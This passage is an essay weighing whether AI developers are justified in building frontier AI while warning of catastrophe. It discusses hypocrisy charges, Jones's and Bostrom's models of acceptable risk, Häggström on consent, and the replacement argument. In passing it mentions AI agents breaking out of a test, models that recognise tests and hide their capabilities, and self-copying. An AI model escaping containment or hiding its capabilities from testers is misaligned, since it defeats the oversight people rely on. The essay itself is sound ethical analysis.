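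Another defence concerns relative disadvantage. If Molly's father gives away the money for a bicycle, he has to explain to her why Johnny's father bought Johnny one. Cohen sees some merit in this defence, because a tax on everyone would spare Molly's family the special sacrifice. Similarly, a company that held back alone would suffer disadvantages that it would avoid if all companies were limited. But losing market share is a poor reason for exposing Molly to a risk of death.

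Cohen also grants that some egalitarians can do more for equality by staying rich, because wealth gives them access to people who make decisions. He finds this more credible where a democratic movement for equality is a remote prospect. This justification is the closest match for a safety-minded AI company, which may say that it needs to be at the frontier before governments and rivals will listen. Someone who gives this justification has to use the access for the cause.

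The analogy is too favorable to developers in one respect. An egalitarian who keeps money leaves an existing injustice in place, but a developer who trains a more dangerous model may create a new danger. *If You’re an Egalitarian … so What?* (2022) takes up the objection that Cohen asks too much of individuals. That objection is far less persuasive as a defense of developers, because giving away most of one's income is a lot to ask, whereas most people already live without endangering strangers.

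### Do they believe what they say?

The charge of insincerity became popular as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), Andrew Ng, who co-founded the education company Coursera, says that talk of extinction serves business purposes by winning publicity, convincing investors that the technology is powerful, and encouraging governments to pass laws that would crush cheaper, freely available models. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Marx (2026) also thinks that such stories generate press and impress investors.

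Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes a more careful version of the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that a company worth a trillion dollars needs to sell something enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. He accepts that the risk may be real, and calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". But if they are unintentional, nobody is being insincere. His own research also fits poorly with the theory. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which one would expect in commercials for any business software.

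Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, is weaker evidence for the hype theory than it first appears. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the prospectus says AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts its risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's and 50,400 for Quantinuum's. Quantinuum makes quantum computers and has no existential risk to advertise, yet its section is also much longer than Meta's. The finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They have a legal reason to do so, since investors can sue over a risk the company left out.

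In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi complained of the opposite problem. He found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine matter and plays down the danger "quite a lot". If Anthropic's executives talked about extinction mainly to excite investors, it would be strange to play it down in the one document written for investors. But doing so also makes them look less candid, since Amodei has publicly put the chance of things going really badly at 25%.

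The shares sold very well. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said in Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that people were buying while "very nervous about what's happening", as though it were their last chance to make money. This shows that the warnings didn't put investors off, but not that they attracted investors, let alone that Amodei made them for that purpose. Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed his call for a slowdown to suit the offering, though the article is not very reliable, since it describes the attack on Hugging Face as a joint project.

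There is stronger evidence on the other side. Amodei was discussing AI risk by 2013, so he can hardly have taken up the subject to promote a share sale in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a 62-page record of a strategy discussion about AI risk that he joined in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race and hoped to get developers to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

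Altman's and Musk's early warnings about AI also suggest that such warnings were not marketing. Astral Codex Ten slightly overstates the case for Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind by 2014, but he had little to gain from frightening people about AI. If the warnings were good marketing, it is surprising that Meta, which makes its money from advertising, adopted them so late.

Early warnings show what people used to believe, but financial sacrifices are better evidence of what they believe now. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he risked losing $2 million in equity. Coxon gave up unvested Anthropic shares. Their resignations are good evidence that they were sincere, but weaker evidence about the people who stayed. The companies' sacrifices are harder to interpret. By Anthropic's account, it had a working version of Claude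 in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and held it back for fear of starting a race. That probably cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue, but it released Claude in March 2023, after the race had started anyway.

Lobbying is another test, because a company that believes its own warnings should be willing to accept some restrictions on itself. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta argued against it. Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic asked for amendments, including weaker enforcement before any harm had occurred. After getting many of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which became law.

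This record fits poorly with Ng's theory, because companies stoking fear to obtain regulation should have welcomed SB 1047, and three of the largest fought it. It is also awkward for OpenAI, because Altman had asked the US Senate the year before to create an agency to license powerful models. OpenAI said such rules should be federal. That position is respectable, but it is also convenient when no federal rules are on the way. Anthropic's support fits sincere concern better, though the changes it requested would also have suited a company with ordinary commercial worries.

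Altman's emphasis has also varied with his audience. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts his 2015 blog post with what he told Congress in 2023, when he listed privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity among his concerns and left out extinction. The omission is evidence of evasiveness, but someone trying to hype the risk of extinction would have mentioned it.

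The blogger Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, finds the extinction scenarios too silly to believe. But he has followed the people who believe them for his whole adult life, and thinks two decades of explicit argument have earned them "the right to be treated as sincere". His judgment is useful because he doesn't share their fear. He is very probably right about Amodei and many safety researchers, but it is harder to be confident about Altman. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, sensibly points out that Amodei can care about both investors and safety.

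Even proof of insincerity wouldn't show that AI is safe. Whether a superintelligence would kill people depends on how such systems behave, not on executives' financial motives. Someone who worried only because company leaders warned of the danger would lose their evidence and would need better evidence. Much of it comes from people who aren't selling AI. In a survey that Astral Codex Ten cites, over half of AI researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, though the share fell below 40% under another wording of the question. Some sceptics also have financial interests. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, but his arguments still deserve an answer.

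### Asking others to hold back

The philosopher Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, uses the example of a father who smokes but tells his son not to. Accusing the father of hypocrisy can damage his authority, but it doesn't show that smoking is safe. Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, go further and define hypocrites as people who have undermined their own claim to moral authority.

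For Aikin, acting against one's own advice is hypocrisy only if the behaviour is regular, close in time to the advice, and in similar circumstances. A father who stays up late and sends his small child to bed at half past seven isn't a hypocrite, because children need more sleep. The hypocrite must also pose as a model for others to follow.

Anthropic meets several of these conditions. It continually builds AI and warns of the risks. Its prospectus says that its approach differs from "that of a typical company", and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* interprets the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic is the company best placed to handle the risk. According to thezvi, Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and its central business plan is recursive self-improvement, the process its chief executive most wants the industry to pace.

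But Anthropic is asking for a limit that would also apply to Anthropic, and a player who votes for a helmet rule isn't a hypocrite for playing without a helmet until it passes. To prove hypocrisy, a critic would have to show that the company wanted its rivals to hold back first, sought an exemption, or kept going after the others had stopped. A limit that applies equally to everyone can still favor whoever is ahead, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times has accused Amodei of trying to preserve America's lead.

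Critics who punish only hypocrisy also give every developer a reason to keep quiet, because a company that builds the same systems and never mentions the danger can't be a hypocrite about it. O'Brien and Whelan argue in *Hypocrisy in Politics* that calling out political hypocrisy is worse than the hypocrisy itself. That seems too strong for AI, where the public needs to know whether a company keeps its promises, but critics still shouldn't reward companies for staying silent.

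### Consistent and wrong

Someone who bets their life savings on a horse may have coherent beliefs and intentions. They want to be rich, they think the horse will win, and they place the bet. But they lack a good reason to expect the horse to win, or to risk so much on it.

Geoffrey Hinton's criticism of Anthropic is closest to this. He told Channel 4 News that it is good that the company warns people, but he isn't convinced it should keep building AI in case China gets there first. He would rather slow everything down. He doesn't accuse Amodei of lying or contradicting himself. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 and once put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%, has a similar fear but reached a different conclusion. Goedecke reports that Christiano rejoined OpenAI in September 2026, citing "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible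 loss of control in the very near term.

Hinton and Christiano could both be sincere and consistent, but they can't both be right about whether a worried person should help such a company. Examining their motives won't settle the disagreement. To show that Christiano is wrong, a critic would need evidence about what his presence at OpenAI changes and an argument about how much risk anyone may impose on others without their consent.

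## Are the benefits worth a chance of catastrophe?

The most direct justification for building AI is that it will do enough good to be worth the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he started out as a biologist and joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up the search for treatments, including for diseases that had affected him and his family. Others hope mainly for wealth or scientific knowledge. This argument doesn't require claiming that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same thing, but anyone who makes it needs to show that the gains are large enough and that it is acceptable to expose other people to the risk.

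Call the value of a future without advanced AI U, and the value of a future in which AI goes well V. Let p be the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and count that outcome as zero. Building AI then has a higher expected value than never building it if

(1 − p) × V > U, which is the same as p < 1 − U/V

A developer who thinks AI would make the future twice as good should accept any risk below 50%, and one who expects a tenfold improvement should accept any risk below 90%. That is how someone can take extinction seriously and still want to build. (Zero is a generous score for some catastrophes, since permanent oppression could be worse than having no future at all.)

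But few people who worry about AI want humanity to do without it forever. The more realistic alternative is to build it later and more safely. Suppose a delay would lower the risk from 10% to 5%. It would also cost something, because people would die or stay poor while they waited. If d is the share of AI's value lost in this way, waiting is better when

(1 − 0.05) × (1 − d) > 1 − 0.10

so d has to be below about 5%. V would appear on both sides, so it cancels out. A developer therefore can't defend building now just by describing how wonderful AI will be, because people who wait still get most of the wonders.

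### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to put numbers on the choice between building and not building. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use makes people 10% richer, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past century and a half, and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says that he made up the risk figure. Society should keep the AI running until

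v = g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is now about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10. So society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

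How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. Economists measure this with a curvature parameter, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich a person already is. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra money loses its value much faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

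These results depend heavily on the level of risk, which is invented. Doubling it to 2% a year lowers g/δ to 5, which is below the current value of a year of life. Instead of using the AI for forty years, society then shouldn't turn it on at all, even when γ is 1.

Jones also considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. Even this would justify only a limited risk, because when γ is above 1, money can raise well-being only up to a ceiling. With γ at 2, a person whose well-being is 6 today can never get above 7. If the economy would otherwise stand still, reaching that ceiling would be worth up to a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Ordinary growth would deliver some of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a similar model, also finds that very little existential risk is acceptable when γ is above 1, however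 fast AI makes the economy grow.

An AI that cures diseases changes these results much more than one that makes people rich. In a second model, Jones assumes that society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI, and that the AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

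| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, because the gain and the potential loss from extinction are both measured in years of life. The table is a problem for a developer who puts the risk at Hubinger's 10% or more and justifies building by economic growth, since even infinite wealth isn't worth a 10% risk unless γ is close to 1. Such a developer has to rely on medical benefits to justify building, as Amodei does.

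Jones compares using the AI with not using it, and leaves out the option of making it safer first. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further, and that calculations like his apply from then on. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, some pause is best for certain settings.

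### Living for 1,400 years

Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about extinction, surprised many readers by arguing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today might do well to accept a large risk of it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves drastically.

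Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching it immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching it, as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This limit is high mainly because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

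The 97% comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks the more useful question of how long people should wait if safety research lowers the risk by some fraction each year. Some of his answers, from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are below.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
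| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The waits in the table are longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress. If research quickly makes AI safe, waiting longer soon brings little benefit, and if it achieves nothing, people age while the risk stays the same. Valuing the near future more than the distant future usually lengthens the waits. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a starting risk of 50% and no progress on safety, people should never launch AI.

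Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year before launch, which produces the right average of 40 years of remaining life but too many early deaths. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of 8 billion people, so the model overstates deaths in the first year of waiting by a factor of about three.

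Suppose the risk is 10% and safety research lowers it by a tenth each year, which is about one percentage point in the first year. By Bostrom's formula, a year's wait has to lower the risk by about 2.2 points to be worthwhile, so people should launch now. At the actual death rate it has to lower the risk by only about 0.6 points, so they should wait. (For delays of several decades the error shrinks, because the people now alive will be older and die at a higher rate.)

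In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up dramatically once developers have a finished system to study. This assumption is the basis for his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He may be right about the speed-up, but he has no measurements to support it. The plan also requires developers to keep the system contained while they study it, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026.

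Waiting can do harm besides the deaths. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects and so push research in a more destructive direction. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, which could make progress more explosive afterward. A pause meant to be temporary might also never end. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, so his list doesn't show that a well-designed pause would be a mistake.

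Bostrom adds that the waits would be much longer if medicine could greatly extend lives without superintelligence. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when AI would be far safer. He thinks less general AI might slow ageing that much, but considers this more plausible if superintelligence is decades away. Anyone who builds frontier AI to advance medicine should therefore explain why a narrower system designed for biology wouldn't be enough.

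### Whose lives count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He adopts this "person-affecting view" for the sake of the analysis, without claiming it is correct. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, one critic replied that this choice determines the answer in advance, because if only people now alive count, and only AI can save them from ageing, then of course they should gamble nearly everything on AI. The critic added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

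That is a good objection to using the view on its own. Bostrom answered that the view could be one part of a more plausible one, and that governments do more for their present citizens than for people who might live in future millennia. Another participant cited a survey in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But people who care mostly about the living may still care a good deal whether anyone comes after them, and Bostrom's model gives that concern no weight.

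In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble more. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, so people who agree on every probability could still want different launch dates.

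Jones counts people who haven't been born yet, but discounts their welfare. With γ at 2, discounting it less lowers the largest risk worth taking for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the limit falls to zero as the discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, however, discounting less raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because countless future people would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives an example without this faster growth, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Someone who simply adds up years of life would still accept a 50% risk.

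These results again compare building with never building. Future people who would benefit from AI would still benefit if it arrived ten years late, but they would never be born if it killed their ancestors. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites an older and fairly conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. If each of their lives counts as much as ours, a year's delay that led to 62 million deaths would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just 1 part in 160 million. Bostrom argued in 2003 that such a view could justify even very long delays.

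Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, has some sympathy for this reasoning but now considers it an impractical detour. He sees little need to argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone alive by 2030. He is right that the case for caution doesn't depend on those future people. In Bostrom's own table, people who care only about the living should wait 2.6 years if the risk is 20% and research can halve it every year.

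### The driver who asks first

The average benefit can be positive even when many of the people who bear the risk would refuse it. Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anybody would decline. Writing in August 2025, before GPT-5 came out, Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's decision to release it. The taxi driver at least asks his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

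The taxi case is easy partly because five minutes is worth so little. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, some families would tell the driver to jump, but they would still expect him to ask first. Bostrom's surgery analogy has the same implication, since a surgeon who thinks an operation is in the patient's interest must normally get the patient's consent. When a critic on LessWrong raised this, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can study the trade-offs whoever ought to decide. That is a fair defence of his paper, but it doesn't justify a company that is already building AI without the consent of the people it puts at risk.

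Häggström finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The report Häggström cites is dated 1946, so some doubt remained even after the test. The project had gone ahead without asking the rest of humanity, and the people in charge did not know then, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

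When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report said the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that further research was needed. Häggström finds this eerily similar to physicists' assessment of whether a nuclear explosion would spread through the air. AI risk is in one respect harder to assess, because the physicists could calculate the danger and nobody can do a comparable calculation for a new model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. Because AI companies release new models repeatedly, Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

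Civil aviation has far stricter limits. American and European regulators generally expect the maker of an airliner to show that each kind of failure that could destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For a ten-hour flight, that is a 1 in 100 million chance for each kind of failure, and Hubinger's 10% is ten million times as high. The comparison is rough, because engineers can test aircraft parts, while Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about the whole world over a decade. AI might also do far more good than a flight. But airline passengers choose to fly, and a crash doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

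Häggström accepts that if every person on Earth had a veto, no large project could ever go ahead. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he goes further and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could collect that agreement, and a majority vote would still expose the people who voted no to the risk.

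A defender of building could answer that people don't consent to delay either. A woman dying of cancer in 2030 never agreed to a slowdown that kept a cure from her. She has a real complaint, which is a reason to keep any delay as short as safety allows. But most people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to be slow in rescuing them from an existing one. A developer who wants to treat the two alike should at least ask the people in danger. If most of them would willingly accept the risk, as Bostrom's reasoning suggests they might, asking them would strengthen the developer's case.

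### Is the risk a throw of the dice?

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on what developers and governments do. He thinks critics are fundamentally mistaken when they imagine AI development as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. Developers can train a model carefully or carelessly, learn to see more of what it is doing inside, and hold it back if something looks wrong. Well-built AI might also help defend people against AI that others built badly. Amodei doesn't think anyone can reduce the risk to zero, but he believes the right choices can make it very small.

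He is right that the risk isn't fixed. This doesn't conflict with his earlier estimate of 25%, because a forecast can average over good and bad choices. But someone who thinks good choices would make the risk very small, and still puts it at 25%, must expect a fair number of bad ones. And billions of people have no say in how Anthropic or OpenAI trains its models, so others still decide the risk for them.

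His point also supports delay at least as much as it supports building. Rolling dice corresponds to the top row of Bostrom's waiting-time table, where research never makes AI safer. In that row, people should launch now, or never if the risk is as high as 99%. Waiting makes sense only in the rows where people can lower the risk. So if Amodei is right that they can, he has a reason to take more time.

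Amodei accepts part of this. He wants the industry to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons. One is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a concern about what other people would do. Another is that AI will bring great benefits, but a temporary pause would preserve most of them. The third is that AI can be built safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But if AI can be built safely, that is a reason to build it once somebody knows how. In September, Hubinger said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

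Developers also need a way to tell whether their choices have worked. Häggström argues that the tests companies run before release can't establish this. No finite set of tests covers everything a model will encounter in use, and a model clever enough to recognise a test might hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run. He concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that so far they have failed to do so. Even someone who thinks he is too pessimistic about testing can agree that a developer who promises a very small risk should give the public some evidence.

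A good argument for continuing to build for a while is that some safety research may need more capable models. A pause that came too early would waste time that would be more useful later. But someone must then be able to stop when the time comes. In half of Bostrom's eight scenarios for a pause after the system exists, a starting risk of 50% calls for waiting 1.3 years before release. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is a few months ahead of its competitors, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead well before the pause ended.

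## Does it help to build AI because someone less careful would?

A company that pauses alone to make its AI safer may just hand the lead to a rival that doesn't. Many developers give the same fear as their reason for building AI in the first place. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, quotes Anthropic's version. Anthropic denies that it contradicts itself by building something so dangerous, and calls its work "a calculated bet": "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave the frontier to "developers less focused on safety". This is the replacement argument. Spelled out, it has four premises:

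1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. Those developers will be less careful, so their AI will be more dangerous.
3. By joining them, the company lowers the total risk, even counting the danger it adds by making the others hurry.
4. It is acceptable to do dangerous work that lowers the total risk.

If all four lines are true, the company may build AI. People who defend AI companies in conversation often stop after line 1. That line shows only that staying out wouldn't prevent AI from being built, and it is much easier to establish than line 3.

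OpenAI was founded on the same reasoning. In a May 2015 email that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI as a non-profit that December. Amodei worked there until the end of 2020. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he says he and his Anthropic co-founders left because they didn't feel OpenAI's leadership was taking safety seriously. In 2023 Musk founded xAI, saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could but that a pause didn't seem realistic.

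### George's job offer

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will push the research with more zeal.

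Williams denied that George should obviously take the job, as he should if only results matter. He held that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, and that George would lose some of his integrity if he dropped a deep conviction whenever a worse person would otherwise act. A worried engineer can turn down OpenAI on these grounds without calculating the consequences. But if George's refusal speeds up a weapons programme, his integrity does little for the victims. Williams's argument is a good reason to think that George may refuse, but a weaker reason to think that he must.

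George also has a better excuse than the founder of an AI company. If he turns down the one vacancy at his laboratory, somebody else will soon fill it. Anthropic's founders weren't filling a vacancy, and if they had never started the company, only some of its investors' money and some of its recruits would have gone to rivals. George can also work slowly once he has the job, whereas a frontier company has to keep up with its rivals to stay at the frontier.

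Jonathan Glover examines a related excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a difference that any villager would notice, but all the villagers go hungry. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter changes whether he dies. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone harms nobody.

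If five companies are racing, each can truthfully say that the race would go on without it, even though the race consists only of those five. So a company can't defend itself just by saying that it makes no difference. George's defence is instead that he makes things better, and a company that uses this defence has to show that it does too.

Parfit applied the same test to good deeds. Suppose four people can rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth volunteer is standing by. One of the four could instead save ten other people on her own. If she stays with the miners, she can't claim to have saved twenty-five of them, because the volunteer would have taken her place. Meanwhile, ten people die whom only she could have saved. Similarly, if powerful AI is coming regardless, so are most of the cures it would bring. A developer that relies on the replacement argument can claim credit only for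 cures that arrive sooner, or more safely, because of its work.

### Rotblat leaves, Carlsmith joins

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he describes learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he left. Almost everyone else stayed, some because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

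Germany had scaled back its programme in 1942, so for two years the scientists were racing a rival that had nearly stopped competing. Line 1 of their replacement argument was therefore false, though they were sincere and, given what they knew, may have been right to worry.

AI developers have feared different rivals over time. In 2015 Altman was worried about Google. In 2020 Amodei was worried about OpenAI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI means depriving people of its benefits or placing it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The field has changed too, so this shift needn't be a sign of bad faith. Amodei told CFR that until DeepSeek appeared, only three to five companies could produce frontier models, all of them American. But anyone who builds because of a rival should keep checking how much of a threat that rival is. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing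 the Frontier Essay*, thezvi estimates a larger American lead over China than Amodei does, and is less worried that China would push the frontier much further if American companies slowed down.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about how AI might take over, made the opposite choice from Rotblat. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained why he was leaving a foundation that funds AI safety research for a job at Anthropic, where he would help shape the character of its model, Claude. He thought the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He took the job mainly because he thought the work itself was important and that he could do it well.

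His reasoning is easier to defend than his employer's. One philosopher working on Claude's values barely speeds up the race, so he can accept the job even if he isn't sure that Anthropic should exist. But Glover would also count the side effects. When a thoughtful critic joins a company, it becomes more respectable, and other thoughtful people find it easier to join, including people who will work on making its models more powerful.

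### When joining the race lowers the risk

Line 3 is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer stays out, and s the risk if it builds powerful AI first. Its entry makes the others hurry, which adds a to their risk. It gets there first with probability q. Once it has entered, the total risk is

q × s + (1 − q) × (r + a)

This is lower than r only if

q × (r + a − s) > a

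Building AI to beat a more dangerous rival helps only if the risk avoided by winning, multiplied by the chance of winning, is greater than the risk added by making everyone hurry.

Suppose rivals would run a 20% risk on their own and the careful developer would run a 10% risk. (All these numbers are invented.) If the careful developer's entry adds 2 percentage points to the rivals' risk, entering lowers the total risk only if q is above 2/12, or one in six. If it adds 5 points, q has to be above 5/15, or one in three. The table shows the total risk if the developer enters, compared with 20% if it stays out.

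| Chance that the careful developer builds first | Entry adds 2 points | Entry adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20.8% | 23.5% |
| 1 in 5 | 19.6% | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 16% | 17.5% |
| 4 in 5 | 12.4% | 13% |

One of five equally matched companies has a one-in-five chance of building AI first. Even if it would carry half its rivals' risk, its entry barely helps if it adds 2 percentage points of risk, and does harm if it adds 5. This gives a careful company a strong reason to try to lead, but trying harder probably hurries the others more.

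The result also depends on how much more careful the developer really is than its rivals. If its own risk is 18% and its entry adds 2 points, entering lowers the total risk only if q is above one half. If its own risk is 20%, the same as its rivals', entering can never lower the total.

Another assumption is that the race ends when somebody wins. If the careful developer builds first and its rivals then build anyway, at 22% risk, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.78, or about 30%, assuming the risks are independent. To get the benefit in the table, the careful developer has to use its AI, or its influence, to stop everyone else's AI or protect people against it. Amodei expects well-built AI to help defend people against carelessly built AI, and the replacement argument holds only if he is right.

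A company that has already entered has a better argument for staying than it had for entering. Take the first row of the table, where a company with a one-in-ten chance of winning raised the total from 20% to 20.8%. It should never have entered. But if it now quits and its rivals keep up their new pace, the risk is 22%, so it does less harm by carrying on. That is an uncomfortable result, because it lets a mistake justify its own continuation. (The conclusion changes if the company keeps speeding up its rivals for as long as it stays, or if they would relax once it left.)

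Even the favourable rows show only that building is better than staying out of an uncontrolled race. A total risk of 16% is better than 20%, but the formula leaves out a much better option, an agreement under which every developer would wait until the risk was 5%.

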